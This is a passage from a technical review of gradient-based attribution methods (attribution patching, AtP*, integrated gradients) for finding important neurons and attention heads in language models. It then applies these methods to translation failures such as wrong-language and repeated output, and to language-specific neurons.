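This measure is a fair way to compare rankings, but it relies on hindsight, so a researcher can't use it to decide when to stop. Someone who has just verified 16 neurons doesn't know that the fifth important one is at rank 900, or even that there is a fifth.

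### The rival methods

The simplest alternative is to patch the neurons in random order. With a million candidates, finding the most important one takes 500,000 passes on average, and finding all of the top ten takes about 909,000. If there are many pairs of prompts, a better version first patches each neuron on one pair, then uses the remaining pairs to measure only the neurons that seem promising.

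The other three methods patch many neurons at once. They assume that the effect of patching a group is close to the sum of the effects of patching each neuron separately.

Subsampling patches a random subset of neurons in each pass. Every neuron has a small chance p of being included, and Kramár and colleagues tried 1% and 3%. A neuron's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. If the metric drops by 3.2 on average when the neuron is in the subset and by 3.0 when it isn't, the neuron scores 0.2. Each pass provides some information about every neuron, but the effects of thousands of other neurons add noise. If neurons interact in pairs, the score is off by p times the sum of the neuron's interactions with all the others, which is a reason to keep p small.

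The Blocks method randomly assigns neurons to fixed blocks and patches each block once. It then patches neurons individually, starting with those in the block that had the largest effect. With a million neurons in blocks of 250, the first stage takes 4,000 passes, and each block searched in the second stage takes another 250. Larger blocks shorten the first stage but lengthen the second.

Hierarchical search reduces this trade-off by nesting blocks inside larger blocks. If only one of a million neurons had any effect, the search could divide the neurons into three groups, patch each group, and repeat the process on the group with the effect. It would find the neuron after 13 rounds, or 39 passes. In real models, however, many neurons have some effect, and a group containing one strongly helpful and one strongly harmful neuron may appear to have no effect.

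### Results on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues ran these searches on Pythia language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The metric was the loss on the right next token, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. For feed-forward neurons there were three tests:

- One pair of prompts in which the model has to name the country of a city, with Barcelona as the original and Beijing as the contrast.
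- One pair of unrelated fragments of ordinary text.
- One hundred pairs in which the next word should be "a" or "an", depending on a noun earlier in the prompt.

Attribution patching found the important neurons with the least compute. The other methods all beat patching in random order, but none came close enough to make the gradient unnecessary. The setup favored these other methods, because Kramár and colleagues chose the block sizes, sampling rates and similar settings that minimized each one's compute, whereas attribution patching has nothing to tune.

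The Barcelona and Beijing prompts differ in only one word, which might disturb the model so little that a straight line approximates its response unusually well. That makes the unrelated fragments an important test, and attribution patching did only somewhat worse on them. Kramár and colleagues take this as a hint that the method would also work for zero or mean ablation, though they didn't test either. This would matter for translation, where a contrasting sentence of equal length isn't always available.

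On the easier prompts, false negatives were a small minority of the top neurons, but they increased the compute needed to find all of those neurons. Kramár and colleagues trace the false negatives to two causes.

### False negatives from saturation

The first-order estimate uses the slope at the original activation, so it fails if the metric is flat there but steep closer to the patched value. Suppose the metric is m = min(a, 1), which rises with the activation a until a = 1 and then stays flat. At a = 2 the gradient is 0, and the estimated effect of zeroing the neuron is 2 × 0 = 0. Zeroing it actually lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the estimate puts a neuron with an effect of 1 at the bottom of the ranking.

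In Pythia this happens mainly in attention. A head scores each token it can read from by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88 to 0.119. A linear estimate from the slope at 6 predicts a drop of 0.02, about 45 times too small.

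Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating this step exactly. They compute the attention weights that patching each query or key would produce, then multiply the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, and it removed most of the attention false negatives on the city prompts.

The repair doesn't change the scores of feed-forward neurons. For them, computing the score from the neuron's activation instead of its input avoids the most obvious kind of saturation. Suppose a neuron turns its input z into an activation a = max(0, z), where z is −1 on the original sentence and 3 on the contrasting one, and each unit of activation lowers the metric by 0.5. Patching raises the activation from 0 to 3 and lowers the metric by 1.5. The gradient with respect to z is 0 because the neuron is off on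 the original sentence, so a score computed from z would miss this effect. The gradient with respect to a is −0.5, which gives a score of (0 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1.5, equal to the actual drop. Kramár and colleagues compute neuron scores from a for this reason. The intervention has the same effect whether z or a is patched.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide some support for this choice. They added a curvature correction to the first-order estimate, which removed 56% to 67% of the error for neurons scored at their inputs but only 2% to 7% for neurons scored at their activations. This is probably because activation-based estimates have little curvature left to correct. The small gain doesn't prove that those estimates were accurate, though, because such a correction also does nothing in a completely flat region, such as min(a, 1) at a = 2. A neuron can still get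 too low a score if its output has to pass through a saturated attention head in a later layer.

### False negatives from cancellation

A neuron can affect the output directly, by adding its value vector to the running sum that the last layer takes as input. It can also affect the output indirectly, by changing what later layers do. These effects may have opposite signs, for instance when a later layer compensates for the change.

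Suppose patching a neuron lowers the metric by 5.0 directly and raises it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a true drop of 0.5. If the linear approximation gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 9%, as 4.9, the estimated drop is 0.1. Because the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them makes the estimated total five times too small.

Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and computes a new estimate each time. With L layers, the new score is

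score = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_L|) / (L − 1)

where eₖ is the estimate with layer k blocked. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives 0. In a model with 11 layers, blocking the compensating layer gives the example neuron an estimate of 5.0. Blocking any of the nine others leaves it at 0.1. The score becomes (5.0 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.59, and the neuron moves up the ranking. Its score is no longer an estimate of the causal effect, but it only has to get the neuron onto the shortlist.

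AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. In the 12-billion-parameter model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst neuron false negatives on the city prompts. To check whether cancellation had caused these low ranks, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio far above 1 means that something offsets the direct effect. The three neurons that improved most had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, whereas the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low rank, two indirect paths must have offset each other.

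GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. For a 36-layer model, the total is then equivalent to about 37 forward passes, which is small compared with verifying a thousand neurons. A researcher who wants only the top five neurons uses more compute on ranking than on verification, which is why AtP* sometimes looks worse than the plain method on the summary score.

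For neurons, GradDrop is the fix that matters, mainly when there is only one pair of prompts. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so a neuron whose effect is underestimated on one pair will usually get a better estimate on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for neurons on a single pair and plain attribution patching over a large set of pairs. By that recommendation, a study of verb tense across hundreds of sentences would use plain attribution patching.

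### Bounding what the ranking missed

Neither repair guarantees that the shortlist is complete, and patching 200 random neurons from below it one at a time would probably find nothing. Kramár and colleagues learn much more from the same number of passes by patching random subsets of all the neurons outside the shortlist. This is the subsampling method, which is too noisy to produce the best ranking but can rule out large effects.

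For each neuron, let d be the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't, and let s be the standard error of that difference. To test whether the neuron's true effect could be as large as some threshold θ, they compute

t = (θ − |d|) / s

and reject the possibility if t is large. Suppose d = 0.1 and s = 0.05. For θ = 0.3, t is 4, and an effect that large is very unlikely. For θ = 0.15, t is only 1, which rules out nothing. The smallest threshold that the test can reject with 99% confidence is about 0.22, if there are enough samples for the usual normal approximation. They repeat this for every neuron outside the shortlist and report the largest of the thresholds. The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no neuron outside the top 1,024 has an effect above 0.22".

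The neuron with the unluckiest draw sets the bound, so with millions of neurons the bound starts out very loose. It tightens with more passes, since quadrupling them halves every standard error. Kramár and colleagues show two examples where they knew the true effects. In one, a neuron ranked below the shortlist had a large effect, and the test found it fairly early. In the other, there was no such neuron, and the bound kept falling.

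The test takes relatively little compute when the set of prompts is large. Verifying 1,024 neurons on 100 pairs takes 102,400 passes, whereas each random subset needs only one randomly drawn pair. Ablation studies in translation could use the same test, and it would work for any of the rankings in the earlier sections because it doesn't use gradients.

It assumes that effects are roughly additive and that the measurements have no long tail on one side. It also bounds the effect of one neuron at a time, so it can miss a group of neurons that share a function.

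Averaging over prompts also hides some neurons. Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded only to one name and had a real effect on prompts containing it, but almost none on average. They looked only at how the neurons ranked, so their results don't show how accurately the scores predict effect sizes.

### Benchmark scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared attribution patching with its competitors on a different question: how small a part of a model is enough to perform a task? The method being tested ranks the model's components. The benchmark keeps the top of the ranking, patches everything else with activations from a contrasting input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

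f = (m(part) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component patched. If f = 1, the part behaves like the whole model. The benchmark computes f for ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model. The score is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better.

Components here are whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers (nodes) or the connections between them (edges). Some of the scores are:

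| Ranking | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
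| Integrated gradients, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

In the names task, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something away. The model then has to name Mary as the recipient.

Integrated gradients is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over several points between the two inputs. In the saturation example, the gradients at a = 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct drop of 1. The benchmark used five points, so the ranking takes about five times as much computation. The edge scores in the table come from the version that blends the two inputs. Another version blends the activations layer by layer and takes more computation. Integrated gradients over edges had the best average score, and plain attribution patching over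 edges was usually close behind.

Nodes score poorly partly because keeping one node counts as keeping all the connections that leave it. The last row shows that exact patching did worse than attribution patching on Qwen (0.49 against 0.15), even though it computes the effects that attribution patching approximates. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also point out that exact patching measures each connection separately, while the benchmark removes most of them together. A ranking based on accurate individual effects can therefore still select a poor group of connections.

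For the same reason, the benchmark is a weak test of a neuron shortlist. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also notes that the benchmark's components are far larger than neurons. AtP* isn't among the methods in the main results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the benchmark, combining several rankings and discarding components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. Both would be easy to try on neurons.

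### Newer gradient rules

Two recent methods change how the score is computed. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three runs of attribution patching but changes the backward pass. It treats attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalization as constants. For an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, it uses that factor in place of the function's true slope.

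Since Φ(x) is the output divided by the input, this replaces the slope at x with the average slope between 0 and x. For m = min(a, 1) at a = 2, the average slope is 1/2, while the slope at that point is 0. The predicted effect of zeroing the neuron is then 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is correct. However, the average slope also predicts a drop of 0.25 when a changes from 2 to 1.5, although m stays at 1.

Across 100 prompts of the names task, Jafari and colleagues correlated their scores with the results of real patching. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The improvement may be much smaller for single neurons. Patching a whole layer is a large change, and Nanda had already found that the linear approximation works tolerably for small components and badly for large ones. One of the new rules,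 which treats the normalization factor as constant, might even make the estimate worse for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model and concluded that this usually happens when the patch is small, as it is for one neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) uses the new rules with patching in Nanda's direction, so both directions are now in use.

Zhang and Wang's correction leaves the backward pass alone and adds the next term of the approximation:

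drop ≈ (a − a′) × m′(a) − ½ (a − a′)² × m″(a)

where m′ is the gradient and m″ is the second derivative. If m = a² and a = 2, the true effect of zeroing the neuron is 4. The first term gives 2 × 4 = 8, the second subtracts ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, and the result is exact. The size of the second term relative to the first, here 0.5, serves as a warning that the first-order estimate is unreliable. In a test on heads and neurons in a small Pythia model, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the warnings were correct.

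The correction can fix a false negative. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by its true effect on the names task but only 27th by attribution patching. The correction moves it up to 12th, so a shortlist of the top 20 would now include it.

But the correction is hard to justify if the shortlist will be verified anyway, because by Zhang and Wang's count it takes two backward passes per component and prompt, while actually patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. They also mention a newer method, Guided-AP, which patches a few components and uses the results to learn how to correct the estimates for the rest. That seems better suited to neurons, because a search with verification already produces such measurements.

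### From Pythia to larger models and translation

The method has also been used on models much larger than the Pythia models that Kramár and colleagues tested. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ranks the feed-forward neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on each of 46 tasks, from subject–verb agreement to reasoning about other people's feelings. For each task, it patches the top 0.1% of neurons all at once. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same broad type and 2.5% on tasks of other types. Patching neurons found with one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and hardly affected reasoning.

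The neurons shortlisted for an unrelated task are a good control, because there are equally many of them and they rank equally high for their own task. The comparison confirms that the shortlists contain neurons that matter for the right kind of task. It doesn't show which neurons in a shortlist are responsible, or how many important ones fell outside the top 0.1%.

All the models in these studies are decoder-only language models. Kramár and colleagues say that the definitions carry over directly to other designs, but that they can't rule out different behavior in models that differ greatly from decoder-only models. The difference could matter for an encoder neuron in a translation model, because it can affect the output only through the decoder's attention to the source sentence. If that attention is saturated, the neuron's score will miss part of its effect, and the repair for queries and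 keys doesn't extend to neurons.

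## Neurons behind wrong-language and repeated output in language models that translate

A general-purpose language model sometimes answers a translation prompt in the wrong language or repeats the same phrase until it reaches the length limit. These failures suit a neuron search because software can detect and count them. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible in LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023.

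Their prompt consists of the source sentence after a label such as "English:", followed by "German:" for the model to continue. They tested it with no example translation and with one. Wrong-language output was common without an example and rare with one, so they studied it in the first setting and repetition in the second:

| Direction | Wrong language (no example) | BLEU of those outputs | Repetition (one example) | BLEU of those outputs |
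|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 45.2% | 1.7 | 1.41% | 12.6 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% | 3.1 | 1.46% | 2.1 |
| Chinese to English | 4.9% | 8.8 | 0.35% | 2.1 |
| German to English | 2.2% | 23.2 | 0.18% | 6.1 |

Outputs with neither error averaged between 17.6 and 36.7, depending on the translation direction. The 12 wrong-language outputs for German to English averaged 23.2, which is suspiciously high. The language detector probably misjudged some of them.

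### Adding up gradients along a path

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by integrated gradients, following earlier work that used the method to find neurons involved in recalling facts. They averaged gradients while scaling a neuron's activation from zero to its observed value, whereas the MIB benchmark averaged gradients between two inputs.

Let f(a) be the probability of a chosen token when the neuron's activation is a and everything else stays fixed, and let ā be the observed activation. The score is

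score = ā × ∫₀¹ f′(αā) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1. With m steps, a sum approximates the integral:

score ≈ (ā / m) × [f′(ā/m) + f′(2ā/m) + … + f′(ā)]

Suppose the observed activation is 2 and we take four steps:

| Activation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The gradients add up to 0.40, so the score is (2 / 4) × 0.40 = 0.20. Using only the gradient at the observed activation would give 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, a fifth as much.

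For a single neuron, the exact integral equals f(ā) − f(0), the causal effect of zero ablation. One forward pass with the neuron set to zero gives the same number without approximation. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps, which take about as much computation as 60 forward passes, so scaling neurons one at a time would be much slower than exhaustive ablation. The method saves computation only if each run scales many neurons together, such as a whole layer.

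LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 in all. With the 2,000 examples that Wang and colleagues used for their translation neurons, the costs would be:

| Method | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| One gradient per example | 6,000 |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 3.8 million |
| Zero ablation of every neuron | 705 million |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 42 billion |

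The paper gives the formula for one neuron but not the number of neurons scaled in each run, which affects what the scores mean. Suppose two neurons a and b both have activation 1, and the metric is min(a + b, 1). Zeroing either neuron changes nothing because the other is enough. If we scale both together, the metric rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each neuron scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the effect of zeroing both. Joint scaling can therefore detect neurons that can substitute for each other, but a high score no longer predicts that zeroing one neuron will lower the metric.

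### Choosing translation neurons and repetition neurons

To find translation neurons, Wang and colleagues picked a random token in each of 2,000 error-free translations. Their metric was the probability of that token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the translation. They averaged each neuron's score over the examples, selected the five neurons with the highest averages, and doubled their activations while the model translated.

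Repetition needed a more careful metric. Suppose the model writes "The committee met on Monday. The committee met on Monday." and continues in this way. A neuron that raises the probability of the second copy might promote repetition, or it might simply promote words about committees. The researchers therefore scored every neuron twice:

1. The repetition score uses the probability of the second copy, given the text up to the end of the first.
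2. The comparison score uses the probability of the first copy, given the text before it.

They took the 300 neurons with the highest repetition scores and removed any that were also among the 300 with the highest comparison scores. They used the five remaining neurons with the highest repetition scores as the repetition neurons, and the edit set their activations to zero.

The filter removes neurons that help with the words themselves, but it is crude. It removes a neuron whose repetition score is ten times its comparison score if both scores are in the top 300, and it keeps a neuron ranked 301st for comparison even if its two scores are nearly equal. Ranking neurons by the difference between the scores would avoid both problems.

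### What the edits changed

Doubling the translation neurons reduced wrong-language output from Chinese to English by 18.72% and lowered BLEU by 4.28%. Both are relative changes. The error rate fell from 4.86% to 3.95% of outputs, and BLEU fell from 17.1 to 16.4. Multiplying the error rates by the sizes of the test sets gives the number of outputs in each direction:

| Direction | Wrong-language outputs before | After | Relative change | Relative change in BLEU |
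|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 252 of 557 | 224 | −11.1% | +1.8% |
| English to Chinese | 678 of 2,074 | 642 | −5.3% | +3.2% |
| Chinese to English | 96 of 1,976 | 78 | −18.7% | −4.3% |
| German to English | 12 of 549 | 13 | +8.2% | 0.0% |

The 18.72% is the best of four results, and BLEU fell only in that direction. Where wrong-language output was a serious problem, the edit fixed about one failure in nine for German and one in nineteen for Chinese.

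Zeroing the repetition neurons reduced repetition in Chinese-to-English translation by a relative 8.57%, from 0.35% to 0.32% of outputs. The test ran each source sentence six times with a different example each time, for 11,856 outputs, so the edit removed only three or four of about 42 repetitions, which could easily be chance. The drop from English to German was more convincing, from 47 repetitions to 34. BLEU changed by less than 1% in every direction tested.

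Wang and colleagues also tried editing attention heads. They chose heads by real interventions, then added the heads' average output on translation prompts to the model's activations. This cut wrong-language output in Chinese-to-English translation by 73%, but it lowered BLEU by 37% and made repetition almost six times as common. They conclude that direct edits are either too weak or too harmful, probably because the selected parts of the model also serve other functions that translation needs.

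### Keeping only what every direction shares

They then reasoned that a component responsible for a translation error should appear whichever languages are involved, so they kept only components that ranked highly in every translation direction. For wrong-language output, they switched from neurons to 12 attention heads and divided the added vector among them. The errors fell by 33% to 86%. BLEU rose by 77% from English to German and by 25% from English to Chinese, but fell by 14% from Chinese to English.

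For repetition they kept neurons, and the refined selection did better than the original in the two Chinese directions:

| Direction | Repetitions before | After original edit | After refined edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 47 | 34 | 34 |
| English to Chinese | 182 | 174 | 147 |
| Chinese to English | 42 | 38 | 31 |

For German to English, the main results report a 39% fall in repetitions, which would be from five to three. But according to an appendix, the researchers skipped the edit in that direction because the data for locating neurons contained no repetitions. The size of the refined set is also unclear. The paper lists five neurons, all in or just below the middle third of the model, but mentions 31 when estimating the resources needed to run the edited model.

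The best evidence for the refined neurons is that their effect transfers to other prompts. Zeroing them reduced repetition by 47% to 61% with five differently worded English-to-Chinese prompts, more than with the original wording. But Wang and colleagues tested random attention heads and not random neurons. Almost any disturbance might break some repetition loops, because a loop depends on the model making the same choice each time. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, the refined edit eliminated repetition in one translation direction and raised it by 56% in another, though from a very low base.

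Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, included the missing comparison with random neurons in a study of ordinary text generation. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation rose between the 30 tokens before a repetition began and the 30 tokens after, which takes only forward passes. Zeroing the top neurons reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and this was a larger reduction than zeroing random neurons gave. Adding 1 to the activation of each top neuron caused more repetition than doing the same to random neurons, but the random neurons also caused many repetitions. Repetition is evidently easy to provoke, so a neuron that can provoke it isn't necessarily what normally causes it.

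In all four models that Hiraoka and Inui tested, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, with a second group in the middle layers. The five neurons that Wang and colleagues list are all in the middle group. The results may differ because the studies used different models, or because the comparison filter would remove neurons near the output that promote particular words.

### Ranking neurons by the languages they respond to

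Integrated gradients requires a metric and many backward passes. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) consider such methods too computationally demanding for large models, so in *Language-Specific Neurons* they use activation statistics instead. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), resembles the entropy that Ruiz Wilson computed from the weights of NLLB-200, but is based on how often a neuron is active in each language.

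For language k, let pₖ be the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing by the total over all languages gives shares that add up to 1:

qₖ = pₖ / Σ pₗ

LAPE = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

A low score means that most of the neuron's activity is in one or a few languages. Here are three neurons compared on French and Chinese:

| Neuron | Active in French | Active in Chinese | Shares | LAPE |
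|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% of tokens | 3% | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.19% | 0.01% | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 |

Neuron A is specific to French and B is shared. Neuron C has the same score as A although it is almost never active, a problem that *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes. Tang and colleagues therefore set a minimum activity at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this means a neuron has to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. They then select the neurons with the lowest scores among those that meet the minimum, about 1% of the model. Like Tan and colleagues' frequency rule, the minimum can drop neurons that are rarely active but essential.

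*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that the score depends on which languages the researcher includes. With two languages, the highest possible score is 0.69, so neuron B looks completely general. Adding five languages in which B is never active leaves its score at 0.69 but raises the maximum to 1.95, so B looks specific to French and Chinese. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE can count a shared neuron as specific to each language that shares it.

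Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens in each of seven languages through the model, and every forward pass contributed to the score of every neuron. In the 70-billion-parameter model they found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, mostly in layers near the bottom and top. The second layer has about 7,000, while the middle layers have about 100 each. English has 836, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages.

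They tested the ranking by zeroing each language's neurons while the model answered general questions, with GPT-4 rating the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

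Removing a language's own neurons hurt that language most, and removing random neurons made little difference. But removing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as removing the French ones, so some of these neurons are not strictly "language-specific". The neurons may also depend on the writing system. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model switched to Traditional characters mixed with English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, makes the more general claim in its title.

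### Turning the language neurons up

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, used LAPE to select neurons for 18 languages in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each language, they averaged each selected neuron's activation over every sentence of text in that language, then set the neuron to the largest of these averages instead of zeroing it.

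To measure the effect on output language, they compared the probabilities of the same answer in two languages. For a sentence in language k and neurons from language l, they computed

δ = log P(answer in l) − log P(answer in k)

with and without the intervention, and counted a success if δ rose. The average success rate was 92%. But a rise from −8.0 to −7.9 counts as a success even though the answer in l remains about 2,700 times less likely than the one in k. The score shows that the neurons push in the right direction, and not that the output changes language.

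The translation tests are more informative. Rahmanisa and colleagues translated from English with two prompts, one that named the target language and one that asked only for a translation "into the target language". BLEU scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were:

| Target | Named | Named, amplified | Not named | Not named, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 21.3 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 25.0 |
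| Portuguese | 36.5 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
| French | 27.2 | 27.1 | 13.8 | 28.2 |
| Russian | 16.9 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| Dutch | 14.3 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 10.7 |
| Swahili | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

When the prompt didn't name the target language, amplifying that language's neurons gave much of the benefit of naming it. Amplification changed little when the prompt already named the language, and often made the translation slightly worse. The effect also varied between models. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2, amplification without a named language added 12.5 points for Portuguese but only 0.2 for Indonesian, and with a named language it lowered the French score by 4.2 points.

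Rahmanisa and colleagues also amplified one language's neurons while testing the model on another. When the prompt named no language, this usually raised the smallest Qwen2.5's BLEU less than amplifying the target language's neurons did, and amplifying Russian neurons lowered it. Some related languages helped each other. For example, amplifying Malay neurons raised BLEU for translation into Indonesian, but perhaps only because the model wrote Malay, which shares many words with the Indonesian reference. On a commonsense reasoning test, amplifying another language's neurons lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while amplifying the neurons of the language in use left it almost unchanged.

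### Why the two rankings disagree

Wang and colleagues got weak results with neurons and concluded from them that the model recognizes the target language in its attention heads. The LAPE experiments show that neurons can also change the output language, as they can in some dedicated multilingual models. The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in three ways.

Wang and colleagues changed five neurons, whereas 1% of the neurons in LLaMA2-7B would be about 3,500, divided among the languages. Their metric was the probability of a random word in a correct translation, so a neuron can score well by helping with any aspect of translating. A neuron that contributes a little to every German word could easily rank below one that contributes a lot to common words in all languages.

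Third, the studies edit neurons differently. If the model is about to answer in English, its German neurons may be nearly inactive, so doubling their activations would leave them near zero. Setting them to their usual values on German text turns them on. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on successful translations, in which German neurons would be active, but their edit had to work on failed ones. Setting the same five neurons to fixed values would show how much the type of edit matters. Rahmanisa and colleagues say that the effect of amplifying neurons selected by integrated gradients remains untested, and neither study compares the two rankings on one model.

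### Does switching the language count as translating?

Any neuron that determines the output language counts as important for translation under BLEU, because even a perfect English paraphrase scores close to zero against a German reference. But the amplification results suggest that these neurons mostly control which language the model writes in. If they also helped it find the right words for the source sentence, amplifying them should have improved translations more consistently when the prompt already named the language.

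This argument has a gap, because a neuron can be necessary at its normal activation even if raising the activation doesn't help. Tang and colleagues showed by ablation that the model needs these neurons to write well in a language, but they tested text prediction and general questions, not translation. A better test would zero the German neurons during translation into German, keep only the outputs that are still in German, and check whether those outputs preserve the meaning of the source.

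A finer metric could separate a neuron's effect on the choice of language from its effect on the choice of meaning, without generating any text. When a model translates an English sentence about a dog into German, the logit of "Hund" minus the logit of "dog" measures the choice of language, and the logit of "Hund" minus the logit of "Katze" (cat) measures the choice of meaning. A neuron that only selects German should change the first difference but leave the second almost unchanged, because it raises the logits of both German words by about the same amount.

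## Ambiguous words in context: a gradient shortlist checked against a full sweep

This section covers attention heads rather than neurons because a study of heads provides a test that the neuron searches in translation lack. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, ranked heads by gradient and then ran nearly all the interventions that the ranking was meant to replace. Comparing the ranking with the intervention results shows which important heads a gradient shortlist would have missed.

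A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so testing every head can be practical. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in a translation Transformer's encoder one at a time. Only eight of these removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight raised it. When they pruned many heads together, the model could lose more self-attention heads than encoder-decoder attention heads without serious harm to translation.

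Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model, but BLEU may be too coarse to detect a head that helps only with pronouns.

### Testing one word at a time

The English word "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun the pronoun refers to, which is often in an earlier sentence. In "I found the key. It was in my bag", the translator needs the first sentence to know that "it" is the key. The German word for key, "Schlüssel", is masculine, so the correct pronoun is "er".

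Contrastive evaluation tests this without generating a translation. The model receives the English text, the German translation of the first sentence, and three versions of the second:

- Er war in meiner Tasche.
- Sie war in meiner Tasche.
- Es war in meiner Tasche.

The answer counts as correct if the model gives the first version the highest probability. All the candidates are German, so the choice of language hardly matters.

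The main test set, ContraPro, has 12,000 such examples. EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual language model, got 84.8% of them right when given the five preceding sentences as context. Maka and colleagues also used a test set for French pronouns and another for omitted verbs. For example, English allows "I did too", but the translation may have to repeat the verb from an earlier sentence.

### Forcing a head to attend to the cue

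A head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read from. The intervention raises the weight on the cue, here "Schlüssel", to C = 0.99 at the position where the model is about to produce the pronoun. It does so by overwriting the cue's raw score before the head converts raw scores into weights:

new raw score = log[ C / (n(1 − C)) × Σ exp(hₖ) ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the cue, and the sum runs over the raw scores hₖ of all the other tokens. Suppose the cue is a single token and the exponentials of the other scores add up to 4. The cue's new raw score is log(99 × 4) = 5.98, and its weight becomes 396 / (396 + 4) = 0.99. The other tokens share the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as before.

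The experimenter then reruns the whole test and records the change in accuracy. A rise means the model would do better if this head attended to the cue more. To test whether the model already relies on the head, as an ablation does, one would set C to 0.01 and look for a fall in accuracy. Maka and colleagues chose 0.99 because they wanted to find heads that further training could improve.

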